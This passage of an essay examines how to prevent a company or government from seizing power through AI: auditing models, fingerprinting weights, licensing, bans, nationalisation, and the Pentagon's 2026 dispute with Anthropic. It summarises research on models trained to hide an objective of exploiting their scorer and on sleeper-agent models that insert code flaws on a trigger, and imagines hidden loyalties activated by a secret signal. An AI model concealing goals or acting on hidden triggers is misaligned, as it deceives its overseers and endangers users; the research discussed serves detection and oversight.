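Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help if the company's own official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist retraining or shutdown. This rule is reasonable because training is imperfect, and a model that had absorbed bad values would be far more dangerous if it defended them against correction. But the rule leaves the final decision with whoever runs the training. The constitution also does not cover some models that Anthropic trains for specialised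 uses.

Ten executives could not retrain a leading model by themselves, and the human engineers they would need might refuse or tell the authorities. If AI systems had replaced the engineers, those systems might refuse to help remove their own limits, though they would not sabotage the attempt. A company could strengthen this protection by requiring several people to approve any new training and by keeping no version of the model that obeys every instruction. The protection would fail if a few willing engineers, or one older and more obedient model, could do the retraining.

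Outsiders therefore need to check what the training has produced. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit mistakes in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the model's aim had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, as a customer can, and failed.

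One failed attempt does not prove that the task is impossible without full access. The researchers had also planted the aim themselves, and a skilled conspirator might hide one better. Questioning a model may not be enough to expose a hidden aim. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A model with a hidden loyalty could similarly behave perfectly until it received a signal that only the chief executive knew.

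Auditors also must check that the firm uses the model they examined. They can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, which changes if even one number changes, and hardware in the data centre could block any model with a different fingerprint. This works only if the auditors can trust the hardware and know about every data centre. Outsiders would also need to inspect every generation of models, starting before the firm's AI outclassed their tools, because a hidden loyalty can pass from one generation to the next.

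### Licences, bans and public ownership

A government that does not trust audits can decide who may build powerful AI. Under a licensing system, a company would have to show that a planned model met certain standards before training it, and would lose its licence if it broke the conditions. Officials could look for unlicensed projects by tracking advanced chips and large users of electricity. Bostrom notes that a government could also license only one company. That company would have more time for safety, but it would also be closer to total control.

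The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pausing advanced development and creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. The dangerous research could also continue abroad unless other countries adopted similar bans.

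The great advantage of a ban is that it applies while companies are still ordinary enough to obey a judge, whereas fines, audits and duties to sell have to restrain a company that may already have extraordinary AI. If a ban worked, nobody would have to rely on the motives of the ten. But for as long as it lasted, people would also go without the medicines, wealth and other benefits that such AI might bring.

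Public ownership would let the state keep the AI and replace the owners. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman has suggested a modest version, in which the US government would receive 5% of OpenAI through a fund that could pay Americans a share of the returns. A 5% stake in Firm A would bring in $20 billion a year, or about $60 for each American, if the firm paid out all its profit, but it would not give the government control.

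If the state owned the whole company, it could appoint new executives and decide what the AI was for. It would have no particular need to seek profit, because it can already raise money through taxes. Linch, a reader replying to Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and expects the executive branch to gain a lot of control over what AI systems are trained to value.

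### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how much pressure a government can put on an AI company without owning it. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept and prioritise government orders. They also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage.

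Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The label threatened Anthropic's government contracts and its business with the many companies that supply the military. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. But on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. The appeals court gave more weight to the military's need to choose its suppliers during a conflict than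 to Anthropic's financial losses.

The government had this leverage because Anthropic needed customers and the Pentagon had other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only company with AI good enough for the military, the government could not have credibly threatened to stop buying. But having several suppliers also makes it harder for a careful company to insist on a limit, since the government can switch to a competitor that sets fewer restrictions.

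The dispute is also a warning about the state's motives. Officials used a power meant to protect against enemies to punish an American company that had refused to help with some kinds of surveillance and killing. They could argue that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the army fights. That argument is strong when courts and legislators can supervise those leaders, but much weaker when AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an illegal order.

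### Would the state be any safer?

Some people conclude that state control would only replace a dangerous chief executive with a dangerous head of government. The danger is serious, and most of nonplus's estimate of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. Secrecy would make the danger worse. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

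Recent American policy has some of the same features. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House will share details of its plan for vetting leading models only with a select group of companies. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an executive order also gives the president's chief of staff a specific role in designating the models it covers. Political staff could use such a role to favour friendly companies, and outsiders would find this hard to prove without access to the framework.

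But the state can be involved without the president personally controlling the AI. A legislature can write the licensing rules, an agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss can apply them, and courts can hear complaints. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that choices about frontier AI belong to democratic processes, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, which are both good reasons to involve the state.

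The Pentagon dispute suggests that the company and the government should be kept separate. Lin could rule on the government's conduct because Anthropic was a private company with its own lawyers and a right to sue. The managers of a nationalised laboratory would have worked for the officials they wanted to resist. Bostrom makes a similar case for his model, in which the company and the government each have enough power to block the other. The arrangement could still fail if the leaders of the two joined forces. Then only other branches of government, foreign states or the AI itself could stop them.

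Limits built into the AI therefore have to apply to governments too. A system that refuses an illegal order from the ten should refuse the same order from a president, and neither should be able to retrain it in secret. Bostrom observes that if AI advances very fast, legislators will not have time to write new rules, and much will depend on the judgment of whoever is in charge. Congress and the courts would have to decide who may approve new training, and who may inspect it, before the company or the president could act without them.
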